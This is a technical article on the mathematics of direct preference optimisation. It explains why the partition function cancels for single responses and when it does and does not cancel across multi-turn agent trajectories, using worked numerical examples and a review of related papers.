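# The partition function in direct preference optimisation: why it cancels for single responses and when it fails to cancel across multi-turn trajectories

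## What is the partition function, and why does it drop out of single-turn DPO?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with fewer steps. In RLHF, developers use the judgements to fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a numerical score, and then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-scoring responses. DPO replaces both steps by training the language model directly on the preference pairs with a single loss.

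In DPO, the formula that links a reward to the best policy for it contains a normalising constant, the partition function, which nobody can compute for a language model with an arbitrary reward. When both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the constant is the same for both and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. This argument does not automatically apply to conversations in which the model takes several turns.

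### From comparisons to scores

A preference dataset consists of triples: a prompt $x$, a response $y_w$ that the rater preferred, and a response $y_l$ that the rater rejected. To learn from such triples one needs an assumption about how preferences arise, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper in statistics. It assumes that every response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of preferring one response to another is

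$$\Pr(\text{rater prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the sigmoid function. Equal scores give a 50% chance either way, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Only the gap matters. If every response to a prompt gained ten points, raters would make the same choices with the same frequencies, so no quantity of comparisons can reveal the absolute level of the scores. This looks like a defect in the data, but DPO would not work without it.

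### The objective and the meaning of beta

Scores alone make a poor training target. A reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it was fitted to, and a language model that pursues the score without restraint drifts away from such text, often settling on a few high-scoring answers. RLHF therefore adds a penalty for leaving a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the same model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. A policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ is simply the model seen as a probability distribution over responses. The objective is

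$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence in the second term is the average of the log-ratio $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses drawn from the policy. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

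The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty, in units of reward, for moving the policy away from the reference. The larger it is, the closer the policy stays to the reference, even when other responses have higher reward. Rafailov and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts.

### Solving for the best policy

The objective has an exact solution, and the partition function enters while one is finding it. Writing the KL term as an expectation and dividing through by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into

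$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{g(x,y)}\right], \qquad g(x,y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

The denominator is the reference distribution after a reweighting by reward: each response keeps its old probability times a factor that grows with its score. If the denominator were itself a probability distribution, the whole expression would be a KL divergence, and the best policy would be the one that equals the denominator. But the reweighted probabilities do not in general sum to one. As Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of his course on post-training, sets out, the repair is to divide by whatever they do sum to:

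$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This is the partition function. Adding and subtracting $\log Z(x)$ inside the expectation gives

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big) - \log Z(x)\Big], \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The policy $\pi$ appears only in the KL term. By Gibbs' inequality that term is smallest, at zero, exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. (The argument lets $\pi$ be any distribution at all, which a real network only approximates.)

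$Z(x)$ depends on the prompt, the reference policy, the reward and $\beta$, but not on the policy in training. Because it is a sum over all responses, it does not depend on any particular one. When the policy's KL divergence from the optimal policy is zero, the original objective equals $\beta \log Z(x)$ at prompt $x$, which is the most reward, net of the KL penalty against the reference policy, that any policy can obtain there.

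### Why nobody computes Z directly

The partition function sums over every possible response. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about $10^{470}$ different responses of exactly 100 tokens, and each would need a score.

$Z(x)$ is also the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over responses drawn from the reference policy, so it can in principle be estimated by sampling, but the number of draws needed can be impractically large. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) calculates that if rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, a usable estimate takes about $e^{100}$ draws per prompt, or roughly $3 \times 10^{43}$ (the paper rounds this to $10^{40}$). A response whose reward is one standard deviation above average counts about 22,000 times as much as one with an average reward, and most of the sum comes from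 responses some ten standard deviations above average, which no realistic sample will contain. The figure depends on the assumed normal distribution and should not be taken literally, though Matrenok and colleagues argue that any reward distribution with a long right tail has the same problem. They avoid it by replacing each reward with its rank among reference responses, which makes the distribution known, so $Z$ can be calculated exactly.

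DPO can't even start computing the sum, because it doesn't fit a reward model and so has no scores to put into it.

### The subtraction

Rafailov and colleagues got round the problem by reading the formula for $\pi^*$ backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The reward of a response is thus $\beta$ times its log-ratio, plus the log-partition term. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and for two responses to one prompt that difference is

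$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The two copies of $\beta\log Z(x)$ have gone. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can report for the responses in hand. Putting a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, and asking for the parameters that make the observed preferences most likely, yields the DPO loss:

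$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $h_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ is the scaled log-ratio of the policy in training.

The gradient of the loss raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a larger weight on pairs that the current policy orders wrongly.

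Dropping the partition function loses no information about the reward that matters here. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and prove that equivalent rewards produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy. They also prove that, if the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, each family of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member that equals $\beta$ times a log-ratio with no added term. This member's partition function equals 1, and DPO in effect always works with it.

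### A case with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and set $\beta = 0.5$.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward/β) | Optimal probability | β × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −0.514 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.014 |
| C | 0.20 | 1.0 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.486 |

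The fourth column sums to $Z = 2.793$, and dividing each entry by that sum gives the optimal probabilities. The log-partition term is $0.5 \times \log 2.793 = 0.514$. Every entry in the last column is lower than the true reward by exactly this amount, so the reward of C can't be recovered from its log-ratio alone. The shortfall cancels in the difference between C and B, which is $0.486 - (-0.014) = 0.5$ from the last column and $1.0 - 0.5 = 0.5$ from the rewards. With either set of values, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that raters prefer C to B about 62% of the time.

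Adding 3 to all three rewards multiplies $Z$ by $e^{6}$, to about 1,127, and raises the log-partition term to 3.514. The optimal probabilities and the last column don't change. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 does change the policy, raising C's probability to 99%.

Training on differences can lower the probability of a preferred response. Raters prefer response B to A, yet B's optimal probability is slightly below its reference probability because C is better still. That fall is correct, but the loss on a pair depends only on the margin between the two log-ratios, so it is the same whether the lost probability goes to a better answer or to text that nobody wants. Lambert points to a DPO run on the small Olmo 1B model in which the margin widens while the log-probability of the preferred response can still drift down.

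### What the cancellation requires

The partition function cancels only if both responses answer the same prompt, with the same reference policy and the same $\beta$. Suppose a second prompt has three responses with the same rewards as before, but with reference probabilities of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. Its partition function is 4.710 and its log-partition term is 0.775. The best response to each prompt has a reward of 1.0, so a rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model should be indifferent between them. But their scaled log-ratios are 0.486 and 0.225, which would imply a 56% preference for the response to the first prompt. The spurious gap of 0.261 is the difference between the two log-partition terms.

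The scores must also enter the loss only through their difference. The Bradley-Terry model meets this condition, as does the Plackett-Luce model, which extends it to rankings of more than two responses. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) shows that other pairwise methods, such as IPO and SLiC, apply a different function to the same difference of log-ratios, so the partition function term cancels there too. When a response is rated on its own, there is no second score to subtract, so the term has to be learned or estimated.

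The partition function cancels from the DPO loss whether or not human preferences take the form of score differences, but the optimum of the loss reproduces the raters' preferences only if they do. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that for any three responses A, B and C, the score differences A − B, B − C and C − A must sum to zero. Raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A break this rule. Raters with a consistent ordering also break it if they choose A over B, B over C and A over C each 73% of the time, since the first two rates imply 88% for the third. Wills and colleagues prove that a larger model does not remove the resulting error, because no assignment of scores fits such preferences.

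The last requirement is easy to overlook because the notation doesn't show it. The derivation treats the response as one action, after which nothing random happens before the reward. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and Park, 2024) describes this as a bandit problem, in which an agent makes a single choice and collects a reward. A response contains many tokens, but the policy generates all of them, each token extends the text before it, and the product of their probabilities is the probability of the whole response. One log-ratio therefore covers everything between the prompt and the reward, and one normalising sum, taken at the prompt, is enough. Once a user or a tool replies partway through, some of the text that affects the reward comes from outside the policy, and the model makes its next choice from a new history with its own partition function.

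## What changes when whole multi-turn trajectories are compared?

In a multi-turn task, a user or a tool writes some of the text, and the judgement comes only at the end. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a restaurant table but gives no time. In one dialogue, the assistant asks for the time, gets an answer, calls the booking tool and confirms. In another, it invents a time and books immediately. A rater will prefer the first dialogue, but the two share almost no text after the opening request.

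*DiaTool-DPO* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset of 16,794 dialogue pairs, many of this kind. It has no field for a shared prompt, because the user's messages differ between the two sides after the first request. The lengths differ too. In the simpler half of the data, preferred dialogues with a clarifying question average about three model turns, and the rejected ones about two.

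### States, turns and returns

Such a task is usually described as a Markov decision process. The initial state $s_0$ is the prompt, including any list of tools. At turn $t$ the model reads the state $s_t$ and produces an action $a_t$, which is one full output, including any reasoning and tool calls. The user or tool returns an observation $o_t$, and the next state is the longer history, $s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t, o_t)$. A trajectory $\tau$ with $T$ turns runs from $s_0$ to the last action $a_{T-1}$.

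Transitions are deterministic if the history and the model's turn determine the reply, and stochastic if the reply can vary. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) train models that write code for a mathematics problem and read the interpreter's output. These transitions are deterministic because the same history always gives the same output. In *SDPO*, Kong, Ma and colleagues (2025) train agents for negotiation and other social tasks, where transitions are stochastic because the partner's replies come from an unknown distribution.

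Each turn has a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$, and the return is the sum, $R(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)$. Some papers discount later rewards, but here all turns are weighted equally. Many tasks score only the outcome. In one of Xiong and colleagues' examples, a trajectory gets 1 if its final answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. The same notation covers this case if the reward is zero at every turn but the last.

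The Bradley-Terry model carries over with returns in place of single rewards:

$$p(\tau^w \succ \tau^l \mid s_0) = \sigma\big(R(\tau^w) - R(\tau^l)\big).$$

The comparison is between finished trajectories. Nobody has said which turn made the difference, and the losing trajectory may contain several perfectly good ones.

### The loss that early work used

Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, applied DPO to data of this form in their method, Exploration-based Trajectory Optimization (ETO). They fine-tune a model on expert trajectories, let it attempt each training task, and pair its attempt with the expert's. They label the trajectory with the higher final reward as preferred and discard ties. Their tasks are shopping on a simulated website (WebShop), science experiments in a text environment (ScienceWorld) and household chores in another text environment (ALFWorld). The expert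 trajectories average 4.9 turns in WebShop, 14.4 in ScienceWorld and 10.1 in ALFWorld.

Written out turn by turn, the ETO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ETO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^w\mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^w\mid s_t^w)} \;-\; \beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l\mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l\mid s_t^l)}\right)\right].$$

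For each trajectory, the loss adds up the log-ratios of the model's own turns and leaves out the replies it receives. Song and colleagues mask the replies, so their tokens add nothing to the trajectory's probability, although the model still reads them before its next turn. Xiong and colleagues show that including the true probabilities of the replies would give the same loss. The probability of a reply, given the history and the model's turn, does not depend on which model produced the turn, so it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the trajectory's log-ratio and cancels. This cancellation happens within each trajectory and does not involve the partition function. It fails if the replies are treated as text that the model wrote, as Xiong and colleagues say some earlier work did, because the policy and the reference policy generally assign different probabilities to a tool's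 output.

Song and colleagues give a short derivation of the ETO loss. They take the single-turn argument and replace "response" with "trajectory", so that the sum in the partition function runs over all trajectories that can follow the prompt. Each prompt then has only one partition function, and it cancels. Later papers nevertheless tend to describe the loss as having no derivation. Kong and colleagues write that it extends DPO "without rigorous proof", and Xiong and colleagues, who reach the same expression by another route, contrast their route with "a direct plug-in". Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, still derive their trajectory-level loss by the same substitution as Song and colleagues.

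The substitution lacks a justification. The single-turn argument assumes that the policy can be any distribution over the options it chooses from, but a model does not choose a whole trajectory when a user or tool writes part of it. Song and colleagues define a trajectory's probability as the product of the model's own action probabilities. If a tool can give either of two replies between the model's two turns, these products add up to 2 over all possible trajectories, so they are not a probability distribution. Truong and colleagues include the tool's probabilities, which makes the total 1. But reweighting whole trajectories by reward then makes favourable tool replies more likely, as well as good turns by the model, and training the model cannot change how the tool replies.

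### The single-turn identity at every turn

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, object to the ETO loss on different grounds. Their multi-turn objective applies the KL penalty at each turn, to the choice of action in the current state, so they take each state to have its own partition function. They conclude that the partition function cannot cancel because it depends on the current state. Kong and colleagues repeat the claim.

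To see what exactly fails to cancel, take the identity that links reward to log-ratio in single-turn DPO and apply it at turn $t$, with the state $s_t$ as the prompt and the action $a_t$ as the response:

$$r(s_t,a_t) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} + \beta\log Z(s_t), \qquad Z(s) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}.$$

Adding this up over the turns of a trajectory gives the return on the left. On the right it gives the sum of scaled log-ratios, which is what the ETO loss uses, plus one log-partition term for every state in which the model acted. Now subtract the rejected trajectory from the preferred one. Both start from $s_0$, so the two copies of $\beta\log Z(s_0)$ cancel, just as in the single-turn case. The same would happen for any later state that the two trajectories had in common. If they part at the first turn, everything else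 stays:

$$R(\tau^w) - R(\tau^l) = \beta\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1}\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t^w\mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^w\mid s_t^w)} - \sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1}\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t^l\mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l\mid s_t^l)}\right] + \underbrace{\beta\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T_w-1}\log Z(s_t^w) - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l-1}\log Z(s_t^l)\right]}_{\text{residual}}.$$

The ETO loss keeps the first bracket and omits the residual. By this argument, it treats the log-ratios as the whole difference in returns, although they account for only part of it.

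The residual can be non-zero for two reasons. The reward available from the states may differ between the two trajectories, so that their log-partition terms differ in size. One trajectory may also be longer and so have more terms. Even if $\beta\log Z$ had the same value $c$ at every state after the first, comparing a three-turn dialogue with a two-turn dialogue would leave a residual of $c$.

Comparing single turns taken from different states does not ensure that the partition terms cancel. Besides their trajectory-level loss, Truong and colleagues define one that matches turns across the two trajectories, according to whether the planned action and the tool are the same and how many words the two memories share, and then compares the log-ratios within each matched pair. If this is treated as a comparison of rewards, it has the same flaw as comparing responses to two different prompts,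 because the two log-partition terms need not be equal. Similar memories make equality more plausible but don't guarantee it, since one retrieved fact can determine whether a question is answerable.

### A two-branch example

The smallest case with a residual has two turns with two actions at each. Let $\beta = 1$, let the reference policy give every action a probability of 1/2, and let transitions be deterministic. In the first turn, the model chooses A or B, and neither earns a reward. In the second turn, after A, a good action earns a reward of $\ln 3$ and a bad one earns 0. After B, both actions earn 0.

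Write $s_A$ and $s_B$ for the two states in which the second turn begins. Computed from immediate reward, the partition functions are

$$Z(s_0) = \tfrac12 e^0 + \tfrac12 e^0 = 1, \qquad Z(s_A) = \tfrac12 e^{\ln 3} + \tfrac12 e^0 = 2, \qquad Z(s_B) = \tfrac12 e^0 + \tfrac12 e^0 = 1.$$

The policy built turn by turn from these numbers chooses A and B with probability 1/2 each. After A, it takes the good action with probability 3/4 and the bad one with probability 1/4. After B, it takes each action with probability 1/2.

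| Trajectory | Return | Sum of log-ratios | Return minus sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, good | ln 3 ≈ 1.099 | ln(3/2) ≈ 0.405 | ln 2 ≈ 0.693 |
| A, bad | 0 | −ln 2 ≈ −0.693 | ln 2 ≈ 0.693 |
| B, either | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The return of (A, good) exceeds that of either trajectory through B by $\ln 3$, but its sum of log-ratios exceeds theirs by only $\ln(3/2)$. The gap, $\ln 3 - \ln(3/2) = \ln 2$, equals $\log Z(s_A) - \log Z(s_B)$. Raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model choose (A, good) over either trajectory through B 75% of the time, while the log-ratios imply 60%.

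The same gap implies a preference even when the returns are equal. Raters are indifferent between (A, bad) and a trajectory through B, since both return 0, but the log-ratios imply that they choose (A, bad) only a third of the time. Comparing (A, good) with (A, bad) produces no error, because both second turns start from $s_A$ and its log-partition term cancels.

### What kind of policy the identity describes

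The policy in the example picks A and B equally often, although only A can lead to a reward. This is because the partition function $Z$ at $s_0$ includes only the first turn's reward, which is the same for A and B.

The effect is more drastic in tasks that score only the outcome, such as those Song and colleagues used. All rewards before the last turn are zero, so $Z(s) = 1$ at every earlier state and the policy there is identical to the reference policy. An agent in ScienceWorld would act as the reference policy does for its first dozen or so turns and improve only on the last.

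The residual can also be very large in this setting. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the value Song and colleagues used for WebShop and ScienceWorld. At the last turn, the preferred trajectory has a 50% chance of success under the reference policy, and the rejected trajectory has none. The preferred trajectory succeeds, so the returns differ by 1. The log-partition term of its last state is $0.1 \times \ln(0.5\,e^{10} + 0.5) \approx 0.93$, and that of the rejected trajectory's last state is 0. The log-ratios account for the remaining 0.07. If the ETO loss ought to produce the policy that these terms describe, it would be leaving out about 93% of the difference in return.

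But the objective that Shi and colleagues start from contains the sum of rewards over all turns, so the best policy for it does not maximise each turn's reward separately; it also accounts for how each turn affects later rewards. The argument for the residual takes an identity that is correct for one-step problems and applies it to every turn of a multi-turn problem. Xiong and colleagues derive the condition that holds for the multi-turn optimum, in which the partition function at a state includes future as well as immediate reward. Each turn's log-ratio then already reflects part of the reward from later turns, so summing the identity over the trajectory no longer gives the return, and the terms left after the subtraction need not be the ones above.

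## When do the intermediate terms cancel after all?

*From r to Q*, by Rafailov and colleagues, shows that if the partition function includes future reward and transitions are deterministic, the log-partition terms of all states between the start and end of a trajectory cancel. The paper treats each token as an action. Xiong and colleagues extend the argument to whole turns separated by tool replies. Both derivations give the same expression as the ETO loss, with no residual.

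### The soft Bellman equation

The objective is the expected return minus a penalty at every turn:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left(r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\right)\right].$$

The soft value function $V(s)$ is the highest expected future reward minus penalty that any policy can achieve from state $s$ onwards. At a terminal state the episode is over, so $V = 0$.

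With deterministic transitions, taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to one known next state $s'$, and the rest of the episode is then worth $V(s')$. Choosing an action at $s$ is therefore a single-turn problem in which each action has the score $r(s,a) + V(s')$ instead of $r(s,a)$. The single-turn solution applies with that score in place of the reward:

$$V(s) = \beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(r(s,a)+V(s'))/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(a\mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(r(s,a)+V(s')-V(s))/\beta}.$$

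The first formula is the soft Bellman equation. It gives the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it, so one solves it backwards from the end of the episode. It is "soft" because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a smoothed maximum. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that the operation lies between an average and a maximum. As $\beta$ increases from near zero to very large values, the result moves from the best score available to the average score under the reference policy.

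The sum inside the logarithm is the partition function of the optimal policy at $s$, so $V(s) = \beta\log Z(s)$, where $Z$ now includes future reward. If only the outcome earns a reward $R$, this simplifies to $V(s) = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{R/\beta}\mid s]$. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) derives this result by working back from the last token. A state then has a high value if the reference policy has a fair chance of succeeding from there.

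### Summing along one trajectory

Taking the logarithm of the optimal policy and solving for the reward gives

$$r(s_t,a_t) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} + V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1}).$$

The single-turn identity has only one term besides the log-ratio. Here there are two, with opposite signs. Adding up the turns, $V(s_1)$ enters with a minus sign from the first turn and a plus sign from the second, $V(s_2)$ with a minus sign from the second and a plus sign from the third, and so on. Only the two ends survive:

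$$R(\tau) = \beta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} + V(s_0) - V(s_T).$$

This is a telescoping sum, and its last term is zero because $s_T$ is terminal. Subtracting the returns of two trajectories with the same start also cancels $V(s_0)$, so the difference in returns equals the difference in summed log-ratios.

The intermediate values cancel within each trajectory, before the two trajectories are compared, so the trajectories need to share only their first state. They can also differ in length, because each extra turn adds one value with a plus sign and one with a minus sign. Length does matter in the alternative derivation by Shi and colleagues, where each turn contributes the same constant. Xiong and colleagues write their proof for a fixed number of turns and suggest treating a trajectory that finishes early as entering an absorbing state, which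 it never leaves. This padding adds no reward or log-ratio if the policy has nothing left to choose.

The result also supplies the justification missing from Song and colleagues' derivation. With deterministic transitions, the products of the model's action probabilities do sum to 1 over all trajectories, and a policy can produce any distribution over those trajectories. One can then treat a whole trajectory as a single response with a single partition function. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* proves the equivalent statement for tokens, that multiplying the optimal token probabilities gives exactly the reward-reweighted distribution over complete responses. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) starts instead from one partition function for the whole response and recovers the optimal probability of each token.

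### The two-branch example again

In the earlier example, $\beta = 1$, the reference policy gives every action a probability of 1/2, and the only reward is $\ln 3$ for the good action after A. The soft values are

$$V(s_A) = \ln\left(\tfrac12\cdot 3 + \tfrac12\cdot 1\right) = \ln 2, \qquad V(s_B) = 0, \qquad V(s_0) = \ln\left(\tfrac12\cdot 2 + \tfrac12\cdot 1\right) = \ln 1.5.$$

The values at $s_A$ and $s_B$ equal the log-partition terms computed from immediate reward, because no later turn follows. The value at the start changes from 0 to $\ln 1.5$, because it now accounts for the reward available after A. The optimal policy picks A with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2. After A, it still takes the good action with probability 3/4.

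| Trajectory | Return | Log-ratio, first turn | Log-ratio, second turn | Sum | Return minus sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, good | ln 3 ≈ 1.099 | ln(4/3) ≈ 0.288 | ln(3/2) ≈ 0.405 | ln 2 ≈ 0.693 | ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405 |
| A, bad | 0 | ln(4/3) ≈ 0.288 | −ln 2 ≈ −0.693 | ln(2/3) ≈ −0.405 | ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405 |
| B, either | 0 | ln(2/3) ≈ −0.405 | 0 | ln(2/3) ≈ −0.405 | ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405 |

Every sum falls short of the return by the same amount, $V(s_0)$. The sums for (A, good) and a trajectory through B differ by $\ln 2 - \ln(2/3) = \ln 3$, which is also the difference in returns. The implied preference for (A, good) is therefore 75%, whereas the policy built from immediate rewards implied 60%. The implied preference between (A, bad) and a trajectory through B is now correctly 50%. None of these numbers would change if the episode ended immediately after B.

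### Why Shi and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion

The two derivations differ in one premise, the formula for the optimal policy. Shi and colleagues apply the single-turn formula to their multi-turn objective, so their exponent contains only the immediate reward $r(s,a)$, while the exponent in Rafailov and colleagues' formula contains $r(s,a) + V(s')$.

The intermediate terms cancel when each turn's identity contains the value of the current state and the value of the next state with opposite signs. The immediate-reward formula has no next-state term, so its terms do not cancel. Shi and colleagues attribute this failure to dependence on the current state, but the soft value also depends on the current state and still cancels.

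The claim that the term cannot cancel is therefore wrong for their own objective whenever transitions are deterministic. Their formal task description defines the next state as a function of the current state and action, although they later write transition probabilities. They mention *From r to Q* only as a direction for future work on tokens.

The same correction applies to the outcome-only example with $\beta = 0.1$, where the last state was worth 0.93 in the preferred trajectory and 0 in the rejected one, and the log-ratios seemed to leave out this difference. When no turn before the last earns a reward, the scaled log-ratio of each earlier turn equals $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. Over the earlier turns, these add up to $0.93 - V(s_0)$ for the preferred trajectory and $0 - V(s_0)$ for the rejected one. The two sums differ by 0.93, so the log-ratios of the earlier turns already include the difference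 that seemed to be missing.

### What each condition does

If the two trajectories start from different states, $V(s_0^w) - V(s_0^l)$ remains, just as the log-partition terms do when single responses answer different prompts. Pairing a success on an easy task with a failure on a hard one would leave this difference uncancelled.

If a trajectory stops before the episode is over, the value of its last state does not cancel. In the example, suppose the A branch is cut after the first turn and compared with a full trajectory through B. Both have zero reward, but the log-ratios are 0.288 for A and −0.405 for B, which imply a 67% preference for A. The log-ratios differ by $V(s_A) = \ln 2$, the value of what could still have followed. Truncating logged trajectories to fit a context window can cause this error, but a turn limit that is part of the task does not, because the episode ends there.

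The log-ratios would rank the truncated pair correctly if raters credited a promising position as well as reward already earned. Rafailov and colleagues point to work that uses a similar assumption, the regret model of preferences, in which raters judge behaviour by how far it falls short of the best available. Contrastive Preference Learning, which is built on that model, compares summed advantages directly and so doesn't need the values to cancel. Whether this method suits a dataset depends on what the raters were judging.

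The third condition is deterministic transitions. The model chooses its turn before seeing the reply, so if the reply can vary, the identity contains the average value over the possible next states. The trajectory then continues from the state that actually occurred, whose value generally differs from that average, so the two no longer cancel. Within a single response the condition always holds, because the next state is the old text with one more token. Rafailov and colleagues suggest multi-turn conversation and web-browsing agents as applications, but their proof doesn't cover the unpredictable responses that users and live websites can give.

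Finally, the preference model must discount rewards in the same way as the value function. Suppose the objective multiplies both reward and penalty at turn $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ below 1. The identity becomes

$$r(s_t,a_t) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} + V(s_t) - \gamma V(s_{t+1}).$$

If preferences depend on the discounted return, one multiplies each turn's identity by $\gamma^t$ before adding, and the intermediate values cancel as before. The log-ratios in the loss then carry the same weights. If preferences depend on the plain sum of rewards, the cancellation is incomplete:

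$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) = \beta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} + V(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}V(s_t).$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ in the two-branch example, the log-ratio sums of (A, good) and a trajectory through B differ by 1.029 instead of 1.099. The shortfall of 0.069 is $0.1 \times \ln 2$. The error can be much larger in longer episodes, and it depends on trajectory length. If every intermediate state has a value of 0.5, comparing a fifteen-turn trajectory with a five-turn one leaves an error of 0.5.

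*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) notes that DPO and its variants usually set $\gamma = 1$, and proposes a smaller value that gives later tokens less weight. By the derivation above, that change is exact only if raters discount later tokens at the same rate.

### Path consistency

The telescoping identity is older than DPO. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017) proved a discounted version in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, for agents that receive a reward at each step. They called it path consistency because it links the values at the two ends of any path to the rewards and the optimal policy's log-probabilities along it. Their objective includes a bonus for entropy (unpredictability in the agent's choices) and has no reference policy. Adding $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)$ to the reward turns their version into the one with a reference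 policy. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a follow-up method, Trust-PCL, that uses a relative-entropy penalty of this kind.

Nachum and colleagues observed the rewards, so they could train a policy and a value function together by minimising the squared error in the identity. DPO has only comparisons, but it needs no value function because the only remaining value, at the shared start, cancels in the subtraction.

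Path consistency holds along every sequence of actions, including those that the optimal policy would rarely choose. The trajectories in preference data therefore do not have to be sampled from the optimal policy. The preferred one may come from an expert and the rejected one from an earlier version of the model.

Nachum and colleagues also proved a converse: if a policy and a value function satisfy the one-step identity at every state and action, they must be the optimal ones. A finite set of preference pairs is a much weaker constraint. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* concludes that its trained policy matches the optimum at each token only when the loss is zero and the data cover every feasible response. An agent's training set of a few thousand trajectories falls far short of that coverage. The derivation therefore establishes that the loss has the right target, but not that training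 reaches it.

### Log-ratios as shaped rewards

Rearranging the undiscounted identity puts the log-ratio on its own:

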